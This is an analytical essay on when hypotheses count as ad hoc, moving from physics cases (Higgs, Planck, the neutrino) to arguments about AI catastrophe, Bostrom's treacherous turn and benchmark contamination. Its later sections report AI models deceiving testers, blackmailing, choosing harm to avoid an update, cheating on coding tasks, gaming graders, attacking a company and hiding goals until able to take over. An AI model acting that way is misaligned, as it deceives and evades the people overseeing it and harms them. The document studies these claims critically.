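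The paper cites three physicists as evidence that opinion was already moving this way. Schindler answers that none of them says the mechanism has stopped being ad hoc, and that one, Christof Wetterich, was referring to an argument he had published in 1984. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but on Schindler's own account, finding the particle could still affect the charge. One complaint was that physicists knew of no fundamental scalar particles. If the Higgs particle is fundamental, they now know of one, and the generalisation that made it look suspicious is false. Experiments can revise the background theories in his account, so confirming a hypothesis can change the standard it failed to meet.

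### Planck's quantum

Independent evidence for Planck's quantum of energy and a theoretical reason for it arrived at different times. Planck found his formula for the radiation from hot bodies in October 1900, and by December he had derived it, treating the energy of the oscillators that emit the radiation as a whole number of equal portions.

1. Suppose that an oscillator can have only the energies 0, ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on.
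2. At temperature T, the probability that it has energy nε is proportional to e^(−nε/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant.
3. Its average energy is then ε/(e^(ε/kT) − 1).
4. If ε is very small, this is close to kT, the classical value. Giving every oscillator that much energy implies an infinite amount of radiation at high frequencies.
5. If ε = hν, where ν is the frequency and h a new constant, high-frequency oscillators have almost no energy on average, and Planck's formula follows.

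Accepted theory supported making ε proportional to ν, because a law that Wilhelm Wien had derived from thermodynamics required it. But no theory explained why energy should come in portions, and Planck fixed the value of h from the radiation measurements.

The independent evidence came before the theoretical reason. Einstein applied quanta to light in 1905 to explain how it knocks electrons out of metals, and in 1916 Robert Millikan's measurements of that effect gave a value of h within about one per cent of Planck's. Quantum mechanics supplied the theoretical reason in 1925 and 1926, since it implies that an oscillator's possible energies are spaced hν apart. So if a hypothesis is ad hoc when it lacks independent support, Planck's had stopped being ad hoc by 1916, but on Schindler's account it remained ad hoc for about another ten years.

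It would help to know whether physicists between those dates still called the hypothesis ad hoc. Schindler reports that Planck was not very happy with it and that physicists worked for decades to find a theory behind it, but he quotes nobody who used the term. Planck later described what he had done as an act of desperation, which fits the charge but isn't the same as calling the hypothesis ad hoc. The case illustrates Schindler's definition but doesn't show that physicists shared it.

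### Pauli's neutrino

In beta decay, a nucleus emits an electron and becomes the nucleus of another element. If nothing else comes out, conservation of momentum means the two fly apart with equal and opposite momenta, and conservation of energy then fixes the energy of each, so every electron from a given kind of nucleus should have the same energy. In 1914 James Chadwick found that the electrons instead have a continuous range of energies (Franklin, *The Prehistory of the Neutrino*).

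Lise Meitner suggested in 1922 that the electrons all start with the same energy and lose different amounts on the way out. This repair was independently testable, and Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested it by measuring heat. Electrons from a radioactive form of bismuth had an average energy of 390,000 electronvolts and a maximum of 1,050,000. If they had all started with the same energy and lost some of it inside the sample, the heat from each decay should have been at least the maximum. In 1927 Ellis and Wooster found that the heat matched the average, which refuted Meitner's repair.

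In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed, as a "desperate way out", that a light, neutral particle leaves with the electron and that the two share the energy in varying proportions. The particle was later named the neutrino. Here T is the conservation laws, A is the assumption that only the electron and the new nucleus come out, and A' is the assumption that a third particle comes out too. To agree with Ellis and Wooster's result, this particle had to escape without heating the apparatus. Like the contraction of Michelson's arm, it had just the properties that would explain why nobody had noticed it. Niels Bohr preferred to change T. According to IN2P3, the French institute for nuclear and particle physics, he and others suggested that energy was not conserved, or was conserved only on average, and the debate continued for years after Pauli's proposal.

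The neutrino had some independent support from the beginning. Physicists then thought that a nitrogen nucleus contained 14 protons and 7 electrons, each with spin ½. An odd number of such particles can't have a whole-number total spin, but measurements indicated that nitrogen did. Pauli supposed that the nucleus also contained one neutrino for each electron, which made the number of particles even. After Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, physicists came to describe nitrogen as 7 protons and 7 neutrons. They no longer needed the neutrino to explain nitrogen's spin, so the hypothesis lost that support.

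The neutrino hypothesis soon gained more support. In 1934 Enrico Fermi published a theory of beta decay in which the nucleus creates the electron and the neutrino together, and from which one can calculate the shape of the energy spectrum. By the time Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos from a nuclear reactor in 1956, the hypothesis had long been supported by both this theory and evidence beyond the problem that prompted it. The detection removed the remaining doubt about the particle's existence, but the hypothesis had arguably stopped being ad hoc before then.

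Friederich and colleagues cite the neutrino, along with Neptune, as a hypothesis that nobody calls ad hoc any more because independent evidence has confirmed it. The neutrino supports their view only if people once called it ad hoc, and neither they nor Franklin quote anyone doing so. Pauli's word "desperate" comes closest, though he may only have meant that he was reluctant to invent a particle. Of the three hypotheses, the Higgs mechanism is therefore the only one for which Friederich and colleagues or Schindler quote physicists making the charge.

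### A verdict with a date

In *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses*, J. C. Hunt argues that the term "ad hoc" is meaningless if later data can lead people to declare retroactively that a hypothesis is not ad hoc.

The discovery of the Higgs particle may justify saying in 2013 that the Higgs mechanism is no longer ad hoc, but it doesn't remove the charge retroactively. Smolin was right in 1997 that nobody had observed the particle. Grünbaum's types of ad hocness depend on the date, much as a detective can correctly call someone the main suspect on Monday and correctly drop him on Tuesday, when an alibi turns up.

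Whether a hypothesis is ad hoc can also change under other criteria. On Schindler's account, Planck's hypothesis stopped being ad hoc when physicists had a well-supported theory that implied it. The neutrino hypothesis gained and lost its first piece of outside support within two years. Ad hocness can change on any account that makes it depend on what people know, because what they know changes.

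Hunt's objection does count against treating the charge as a prediction. If "ad hoc" meant that a hypothesis would fail, the discovery of the Higgs particle would show that the physicists who used the term were wrong. But Leplin's condition of tentativeness already allowed that an ad hoc hypothesis might turn out to be true. This makes the charge weaker than it sounds, since it can justify low confidence in a hypothesis and a search for something better, but not dropping the hypothesis.

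### Three questions

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three questions about a hypothesis.

Later success or failure can't change whether a hypothesis was reasonable to propose, because that depends on what people knew at the time. Weinberg's proposal was reasonable in 1967, although he wrote that his model had too many arbitrary features for its predictions to be "taken very seriously". Meitner's repair was also reasonable, though it was false.

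Whether it is reasonable to believe a repaired theory *now* depends on all the evidence to date. Bayes' theorem implies that one successful test can make a theory with an improbable repair much more credible, even if no one has explained the repair. By this standard, physicists should believe in the Higgs particle.

Whether a confirmed hypothesis is still ad hoc depends on the criterion. If ad hocness is a lack of independent support, the answer closely tracks the evidence that makes the hypothesis believable. If it is a lack of theoretical reasons, a hypothesis can be both beyond reasonable doubt and ad hoc, as the exemption for the bread of Pont-Saint-Esprit always was.

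Calling a hypothesis ad hoc is still useful once everyone believes it, because it directs research. Physicists who looked for a theory behind Planck's quantum found one. Those who thought the Higgs mechanism too arbitrary to be the whole story developed alternatives such as supersymmetry, which adds a partner for every known particle. The best-known version needs more than 100 new parameters, so it does worse than the Higgs mechanism on one of the original complaints. By 2014, when Friederich and colleagues published their paper, the collider had found no sign of the particles that supersymmetry implies. When a hypothesis lacks theoretical reasons, an explanation is missing, but there may not be one to find.

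## What each criterion needs from a verbal argument about future AI

Physicists disagreed about whether the Higgs mechanism was ad hoc, but they agreed on what the standard model implied because they could calculate it. Arguments about future AI systems are usually verbal, meaning that no formal model determines what they predict. The core theory is often a sentence or two of ordinary language, such as the claim that very capable AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend.

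Nobody can observe the systems that T describes, because nobody has built them. Authors state T differently, so a critic who finds a fault in one version may hear that other authors never held that version. Many authors also give no date, so a year in which their predictions don't come true doesn't clearly count against them.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint about the argument that advanced AI will kill everyone. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and critics have told them that their work will destroy the world. They wanted to respond but found no standard argument, so they chose the nearest thing to one, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

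### One sentence, several predictions

In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the preferences of a mature AI as "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". What someone who accepts this should expect of today's chatbots depends on how she reads it:

- Present systems already have strange preferences, which affect what they do. People should then meet strange behaviour often, even in ordinary conversations.
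- Present systems have strange preferences, but their developers have trained them to act friendly. Ordinary conversations should then go well, and strange behaviour should appear mostly when someone gives the system unusual input.
- Only a mature AI has such preferences. Nothing then follows about today's chatbots.

A million conversations that go well would count against the claim on the first reading, be expected on the second, and be irrelevant on the third. The word "aligned" is just as ambiguous. If it means that an AI wants exactly what people want, then no two people are aligned either, and the claim is hardly alarming. If an AI counts as aligned whenever its preferences would leave people alive, the claim is much stronger.

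Barnett and colleagues seem to have the first reading in mind, since they say the theory most naturally predicts that we would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards the second. They call today's systems noisy sources of evidence because developers repeatedly trained them to sound friendly.

Here T is the claim about preferences, E is the friendly behaviour, and A is whatever connects an AI's preferences with its behaviour. Astronomers had published tables and a list of seven planets before Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, so anyone could see that Adams and Le Verrier had changed the list by adding an eighth. If nobody wrote down A for the AI argument, we can't tell whether its defenders replaced A with A' or believed A' all along.

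Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpreted their past claims or had always made them vague enough to fit anything, and that the result is the same. But the difference matters for the charge of being ad hoc. Reinterpreting a claim is a repair, so the criteria apply to it. A claim that was vague from the beginning never ruled out E, so there was no anomaly to repair, and its fault is that it had too little content.

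### Which inputs one can get

Popper's test requires an auxiliary hypothesis to have a testable consequence other than the anomaly it was introduced to explain. A consequence for the year 2050 technically qualifies, since nobody has to have checked it yet. But it can't help people decide what to do before 2050, and if the consequence is that everyone dies, nobody will be left to record it. To be useful, the argument therefore needs a consequence for systems that exist now.

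To derive one, an author has to add a bridging assumption, an auxiliary hypothesis about how present systems resemble future ones. The blogger titotal shows how much depends on this assumption in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Extending the trend in deaths that AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that figure would describe present technology, and people are worried about technology that may be very different.

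Lakatos's senses of "ad hoc" apply to a series of theories with a common core, so they need dated versions and agreement about what the core is. For Yudkowsky and Soares, a reasonable place to start is their book, which they say in *Resources for Introduction*, an online supplement, they wrote to cover "the entire core argument". But other authors haven't endorsed that core. If one author expects a single system to take over suddenly and another expects people to lose control gradually, a critic who orders their texts by date may mistake their disagreement for a retreat. It is safer to follow one author at a time.

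Judging whether a repair is ad hoc₃ also requires a plan, made before the repair, for developing the theory. Few verbal arguments come with a written plan, and anyone can describe one afterwards that includes the repair.

Leplin's conditions require the most, because they presuppose an accepted theory and a judgement that scientists share. Researchers have no accepted theory of how training gives an AI system its goals, and they disagreed about T before any anomaly came up, so they have no shared judgement for his conditions to describe.

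On Schindler's account, coherence needs background theories with evidence of their own. Some are available for arguments about future AI, but whether they apply to AI is disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which produced a human taste for ice cream that nobody could easily have predicted. Barnett and colleagues reply that selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing an organism learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They think gradient descent is more like learning in the brain, and they point out that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

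Biologists have excellent evidence for natural selection, so the weak point of the comparison is the analogy, as it was in Lorentz's argument from molecular forces. People who find different analogies convincing will again reach opposite verdicts.

Smid's test needs only a diagnosis and an explanation, and an author can give both in words. For example, "its developers rewarded good behaviour" is at least a diagnosis of why a system with dangerous goals behaves well, and readers can discuss it without building anything. But diagnoses are easy to invent, and the test doesn't require this one to be true.

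Bayesian accounts need probabilities, preferably stated before the evidence came in. People who worry about AI often state p(doom), their probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, but Wilcox's comparison requires other probabilities, which hardly anyone publishes. Rough figures are enough when the difference between the two sides is large.

A test of motive needs dated texts, which are easy to find because much of the argument takes place in online posts. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, for example, argues that Yudkowsky made a dramatic prediction that seems overconfident at each stage of his career. Such a record shows what an author expected and when. It doesn't show why he later changed an assumption, but if he published an argument before a fact was known, it can show that he didn't use that fact to construct the argument.

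The inputs come out as follows.

| Criterion | What it needs | Can one get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Popper's independent testability | A consequence for systems that exist now | Yes, if the author states a bridging assumption |
| Ad hoc₁ (no new predictions) | A dated earlier version with the same core | Often, for a single author |
| Ad hoc₂ (no confirmed predictions) | The same, and a record of what tests found | Only for predictions about present systems |
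| Ad hoc₃ (outside the plan) | A plan older than the repair | Rarely |
| Leplin's conditions | An accepted theory, its other problems and a shared verdict | No |
| Schindler's coherence | Well-supported background theories that bear on the repair | Partly, because people dispute the analogies |
| Scott's test | A list of the auxiliaries people accepted when the anomaly appeared | Rarely |
| Votsis's measure | Objective probabilities for all the parts | No |
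| Smid's definition | A diagnosis and an explanation | Yes |
| Bayesian comparison | Probabilities of the repair and of the evidence, stated in advance | Seldom, though rough ones may do |
| Motive or use of the evidence | Dated texts | Usually, but they rarely reveal the motive |

You can apply Smid's test to almost any argument because it requires so little evidence, but the easiest tests to apply are not necessarily the most reliable.

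### Are arguments for AI catastrophe testable?

Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that has passed some test. They agree that asking for evidence of a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable. They call a theory of how neural networks learn "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has no testable consequences for earlier systems.

Their best argument answers the objection that friendly behaviour is poor evidence of what an AI wants. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office may be generous, or she may be planning to poison everyone. Many goals would lead someone to share food, and arguably most of them aren't generous, but we don't take the poisoning seriously without some specific sign of a plot. They think the same reasoning applies to AI systems, which by November 2025 were talking to millions of people a day in situations that their training had not covered. In their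 view, people had rarely, if ever, caught one plotting against humanity.

S.K., an online commenter, answers the essay almost paragraph by paragraph in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. S.K.'s strongest reply is that no existing model could survive on its own or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, both sides should have expected to see no plots, so the absence of plots favours neither side. S.K. adds that the leading models can probably detect when someone is testing them.

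This answers the argument from millions of harmless conversations, but evidence that could not have counted against T can't count for it either, so defenders need to find support elsewhere. If models behave well because they have nothing to gain, they should also behave worse as they become more able to act independently. Barnett and colleagues could use this prediction, because researchers can look for the change before any system is able to take over.

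The two sides also disagree about past incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares list six, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by another Anthropic model, and antisemitic remarks by xAI's Grok. They say these are just what one would expect from "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that every one of these behaviours is distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and hate. S.K. replies that OpenAI's GPT-4o showed an obsession with spirals that is hard to trace to any human motive, and adds that human drives would not be very reassuring anyway, given what people have done to one another.

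Neither side had written down beforehand what would count as alien or human. Humans have done so many things that "human drives" rules out almost nothing, and "alien" rules out little more, because an AI may imitate people for reasons of its own. Barnett and colleagues are right that the six incidents don't confirm the alien theory, but they don't confirm Barnett and colleagues' own theory either.

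Yudkowsky (2024), in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, had already attacked the general demand for falsifiable predictions. In his dialogue, a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money, boasts that everyone who invested got back 144 per cent after two years, and calls it purely empirical to predict the same for the next investors. When a critic says that the scheme will collapse but can't say when, the spokesman calls this unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can predict future payments from past ones without a theory. "The scheme is honest" and "the scheme is a fraud" are both guesses about a cause that nobody has seen, and both fit the past payments.

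Yudkowsky also gives the example of a coin that you say always lands heads and I say is fair. One toss has an even chance of refuting you and can't refute me, but that is no reason to believe you. He concludes that being easy to refute is convenient in a belief, but that some true beliefs are not easy to refute.

Yudkowsky's Ponzi scheme comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks an untestable claim must be false, but it does less to show that a particular untested claim is credible. We suspect the Ponzi scheme because we know about earlier frauds, and an auditor could check where the money comes from. Yudkowsky accepts that when two theories fit the same observations, we have to choose between them using what else we know about the world, but in the case of AI, that background knowledge is itself in dispute.

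The lack of a date is also only a partial excuse, because a prediction without one can still lose support as time passes. Suppose the critic thinks that a fraudulent scheme would collapse within ten years and that each year is equally likely. After five years without a collapse, the odds that the scheme is a fraud have halved. The critic can avoid this loss only by saying nothing about when the collapse would come. Predicting an outcome also doesn't require predicting every step. Someone who leaves an ice cube in a warm kitchen can be sure that it will melt without knowing what shape it will have in ten minutes, though she does know that it will be smaller.

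Defenders of pessimistic arguments can fairly object that the demand for testability applies to optimists too. If an optimist and a pessimist expect the same things until the day a superintelligence either kills everyone or doesn't, no evidence before then will favor either view, so the optimist's claim is as untested as the pessimist's. They can then disagree only about how probable each claim was to begin with.

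### Are the probabilities any use?

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) says there is little empirical evidence on which to base estimates of AI catastrophe. He grants that experts' subjective guesses may be the best evidence available, but also recommends other ways of handling uncertainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) are more severe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that none works for AI existential risk.

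- She could count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing in the past is similar enough.
- She could calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable model of AI.
- She could point to her record. But skill at predicting elections may not carry over, and records say little about rare events.

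They support the last claim with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. Another does the same, except that she never reports less than 1 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance that the first forecaster scores better, one would have to score about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another. Forecasting scores can therefore hardly reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks.

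The numbers people do give vary widely. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and a quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more. The median for people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 per cent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

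Hickman (2024), who discloses that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events are useful and can inform policy. Judging repairs may not require settling this dispute, though. The Bayesian comparison needs estimates of how likely an observation would be if T were true and if T were false, not a reliable p(doom). The observation can be one that people will make next year. Forecasters have track records on such near-term questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objections largely don't apply.

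### Making a verbal argument assessable

An author can make a verbal argument assessable by writing down the core, the auxiliaries and a date, deriving a consequence for present systems, and recording a forecast. Here is an invented record:

1. Core theory: training an AI system to get results gives it goals that its makers did not intend.
2. Bridging assumption: coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, already have such goals, and tests reveal them.
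3. Consequence and date: by the end of 2027, when testers make cheating easier than solving the problem, the leading agents will cheat in at least a tenth of their attempts.
4. Forecast: this has a probability of 0.8 if the core theory is true and 0.4 if it is false.

If the prediction succeeds, the odds on the core theory double. If it fails, they fall to a third, because failure had a probability of 0.2 if the theory was true and 0.6 if it was false. Someone who gave the theory a probability of 0.5 beforehand would end at 0.67 after a success or 0.25 after a failure. If the forecast didn't include the probability of success when the theory is false, nobody could tell whether a success supported the theory.

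Suppose the agents cheat in one attempt in a hundred, and the author says they must have noticed the test and behaved. She had written that tests reveal an agent's goals, so readers can see that her explanation adds a new assumption. They can ask how likely she would have considered it before seeing the result, and whether agents cheat more when nothing suggests they are being tested.

When authors haven't kept such a record, someone else can try to write one. S.K. reduces Yudkowsky and Soares's book to about a sentence per chapter, which suggests that the core is easier to state than Barnett and colleagues found. But authors aren't bound by a sympathiser's summary, let alone a critic's, so it is worth asking them to agree to the wording before anyone sees the result.

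No author can list every auxiliary. Adams and Le Verrier did not, and the one that fails may be one nobody thought to mention. A more practical approach is to list the assumptions the author would consider giving up, and to treat any later addition as a repair that needs its own justification. A precise version of an argument is also more likely to be false than a vague one, so an author whose forecast fails can still go back to the vague version, but readers will then be able to see how much of the original claim she has given up.

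## Two AI arguments put through the criteria

Verbal arguments about AI give only some of the information needed to apply the criteria, but two well-known attempts to rescue a theory from apparently contrary evidence give enough to apply most of them. People who think highly capable AI would act against human interests have to explain why present systems behave well. People who think language models lack general reasoning have to explain why they score so highly on tests.

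### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why a dangerous AI might behave well. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes a scenario in which driverless cars and military robots become safer over the years as they become smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general system in a closed environment, and its behaviour improves as they make it more intelligent. They release it, and it turns on them. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI with goals unlike ours would cooperate while it was weak and strike once it was strong enough to win.

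The parts of the argument are as follows.

- T: a highly capable AI would act against human interests.
- A: an AI with such goals would show them when people tested it.
- E: present assistants mostly do as people tell them.
- A': an AI has reason to misbehave only once it could succeed, so its good behaviour before then is no guide.

T and A conflict with E only if present assistants already resemble the AI that T describes. Some defenders of T deny that they do.

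Bostrom wrote years before companies released today's assistants, so he had no such anomaly to remove. He was responding to critics who, as Danaher (2015) explains in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, had suggested keeping an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well in repeated tests. Bostrom introduced the treacherous turn to show that such tests could mislead. The hypothesis is therefore ad hoc in the neutral sense, although it addressed an argument and not an observation.

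The date also matters for a complaint by Barnett and colleagues, who say that Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted that AI with today's abilities would be easy to make friendly. Bostrom came much closer to predicting this when he wrote that a weak AI would cooperate, "increasingly so, as it gets smarter". But people who expect AI to be safe also expected it to cooperate, so his correct prediction gives T little support.

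### A weak version and a strong one

Danaher compares Bostrom with sceptical theists, who defend belief in God against the argument from suffering. Critics infer that because some suffering seems pointless, it probably is. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond our understanding, so we can't infer how things are from how they seem. A defender of the treacherous turn can likewise reply that an AI that seems harmless may have plans too long-term and clever for us to notice.

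Danaher asks how much good behaviour would satisfy Bostrom and finds no clear answer. Bostrom raises the treacherous turn against several proposals for controlling AI and warns readers not to interpret it too narrowly. He says an AI might malfunction on purpose, or accept being shut down, if that helped a successor with the same goals. Both good and bad behaviour would then fit the hypothesis.

This is the strong version of A', on which nothing an AI does before it could succeed is evidence of what it would do afterwards. Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from it. One is that the idea is absurd, since it would also make us suspect that a self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing system Watson was biding its time. The other is that, if Bostrom is right to take such possibilities seriously, we should be even more worried than he is and stop AI research altogether.

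*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* reaches a similar position without appealing to deception. It defines the dangerous systems as ones that, like humans, can quietly plot to bring about outcomes they want. On this view, if today's language models are evidently harmless, that shows only that they are not such systems.

The weak version of A' says that some present systems already have goals their makers did not intend, and that their behaviour shows this in conditions where misbehaving would benefit them or where training gave little guidance. Parts of Bostrom's account support it. He mentions a brief moment when an AI first realises that it needs to deceive people, though he thinks it might quickly hide the realisation. He also describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes clever enough to see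 that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. This AI need not have been hiding anything, because it did what people wanted for as long as that was the best method it knew.

Like S.K.'s reply to Barnett and colleagues, the weak version implies that systems should behave worse as they become more able to act on their own. Barnett and colleagues unintentionally suggest that people would have time to check this. They argue that there is a wide range between having no power and being able to take over the world, and expect AI systems to pass through it. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle of that range, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer anyone.

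### What the tests found

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a weak version in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of their book's online supplement. They recommend judging AI systems by how they behave in unusual and stressful situations instead of in ordinary conversations.

Tests of this kind in 2025 did find a difference. In invented scenarios that gave a model some reason to act badly, several models deceived people or chose to harm them. In one evaluation by Anthropic, nine of ten models from various companies were willing to kill a person to avoid an update, or at least acted out that choice. Anthropic found much more deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4 than in the released version. Extreme actions were rare in the released version but more common than in earlier models.

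These results don't measure how often assistants misbehave in ordinary use, because testers designed the scenarios to bring out bad behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that Anthropic's models appear so often in such reports because other companies hardly run these tests.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed too. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says that millions of software developers use AI agents every day with minimal trouble. But in the summer of 2026, agents in an OpenAI experiment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport blames OpenAI, which he says had removed restrictions and run the experiment recklessly. In November the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complained that OpenAI's new model often failed to work out what users wanted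 but was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. He thought it seemed "pretty misaligned".

The results favour the weak version over the claim that good behaviour in ordinary use carries over to every situation. They best fit the story of the sponsor, since a system that training has rewarded for high scores finds unintended ways to score. They fit much less well with a plotting AI that waits until it can win, because such an AI would not attack a company and get caught, or threaten people in a laboratory. The incidents that Yudkowsky and Soares cite in favour of T therefore count against the version of A' suggested by Bostrom's phrase about striking only when strong. A defender can say that present systems are careless and later ones will be more cunning, but then the good behaviour of present systems isn't a pretence.

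### How the treacherous turn fares

The weak version passes Popper's test, so it is not ad hoc₁, because researchers can compare how the same system behaves in ordinary and unusual conditions. It also has enough confirmed predictions to avoid being ad hoc₂, although Newport and others explain the incidents differently. The strong version is both ad hoc₁ and ad hoc₂ because, like a parapsychologist's claim that card readers fail whenever a sceptic is watching, it has no consequence that anyone could check before the end.

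Unusually, the treacherous turn has a plan that is older than the repair, so one can also judge whether it is ad hoc₃. Danaher credits a 2012 paper by Bostrom with the claim that AIs with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. An AI that wants resources has a reason to avoid correction, so hiding its goals fits the plan. But the plan doesn't imply that the AI would hide them perfectly from the beginning, because a reason to deceive doesn't make an AI good at deceiving.

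Schindler's test gives a similar result. We have excellent evidence that people conceal plans they can't yet carry out, which is a reason to expect the same of an AI that plans as they do. People disagree about whether current systems plan this way. No accepted theory gives us reason to expect flawless concealment, and children, for example, are bad at lying at first and get better later.

Smid's test doesn't distinguish between the two versions. Both include a diagnosis of why a dangerous AI would behave well, and both have a familiar explanation behind them, that con artists behave well to gain people's trust.

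Scott's test is stricter. T and the good behaviour of present assistants don't make concealment highly probable, because present systems may have no long-term goals. By her account, scientists may investigate the treacherous turn but would be acting ad hoc if they accepted it as the explanation of E.

On the Bayesian accounts, it helps that Bostrom published A' before E, since nobody has to reconstruct what people would have thought of A' without the evidence. But his description of the turn doesn't include a probability. Suppose that good behaviour is as probable given T and A' as it is if T is false. Wilcox's comparison then depends only on how probable A' was given T. With invented figures, someone might give the weak version a probability of 0.4, perfect concealment 0.01, and the claim that present systems are too different to be relevant 0.8. Perfect concealment would then remove nearly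 all of the support for T. The last repair would reduce that support only slightly, even though it makes no new prediction.

Present success at alignment may also bear on some worries more than on others. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* finds it more comforting about the worry that people will struggle to predict how an AI's unfamiliar motivations apply in a given case than about the central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In Bayesian terms, good behaviour counts against a claim only if it is less probable when the claim is true than when it is false, so it can make the worry about prediction less probable while leaving T nearly as probable as before.

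The criteria about history also give different results. E was unknown in 2014, so it is temporally novel, and Bostrom can't have used it. But he was trying to account for good behaviour in tests, so E isn't novel by Zahar's definition.

### The answers were in the training data

The other rescue defends the claim that language models lack general reasoning and so cannot solve new kinds of problems (T). The old auxiliary (A) is that the problems in a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, were new to the models. The anomaly (E) is a steep rise in scores. The replacement (A') is that the answers were in the training data, which researchers call contamination.

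SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. Each comes from a real problem in a public software project, and a model must change the code to pass tests it can't see. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the set.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human solution or exact details of the problem statement. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the task never clearly asked for. GPT-5.2 included it after recalling when a later version of the software had introduced it.

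The audit also found a problem that lowers scores. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed, and judged that 59.4 per cent of them (82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the whole set) had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. If no model could pass these 82 without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen any answers could still score about 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. The clearest sign of memorised answers was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, about 6 per cent of the set. So there was contamination, but the audit doesn't show that it produced most of the score.

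OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found much less contamination. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. This is some evidence against A', which predicts that scores rise more slowly where models have seen fewer answers.

But OpenAI also estimated that about 30 per cent of these tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of them had tests so incomplete that a partial solution could pass, and engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the set. A defender of T can point to those tests, but they would explain about ten points of the score and not the rest of the rise.

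### Problems the models had not seen

An obvious independent test of A' is to give models new problems. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small abstract games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the aim for themselves, and humans can solve every game. On 3 September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on games that are not fully public. On 96 per cent of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester.

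Astra scored 99.9 per cent when ARC Prize used a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The different harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that sceptics attribute Astra's record scores to heavily optimised prompts, and that rival developers can't use the special harness.

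This is a new auxiliary in defence of T, and the standard harness partly tests it. The harness explains the difference between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, but not how a system without general reasoning could reach 62.7 per cent on unfamiliar games with ordinary note-keeping.

OpenAI had used the same kind of auxiliary in the opposite direction. In July, it was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly on ARC-AGI-3. The core theory was that the model reasons well, and the anomaly was its low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes that score to the way the test handled the model's memory. OpenAI tested this repair directly by changing the settings while keeping the same model, and the score tripled.

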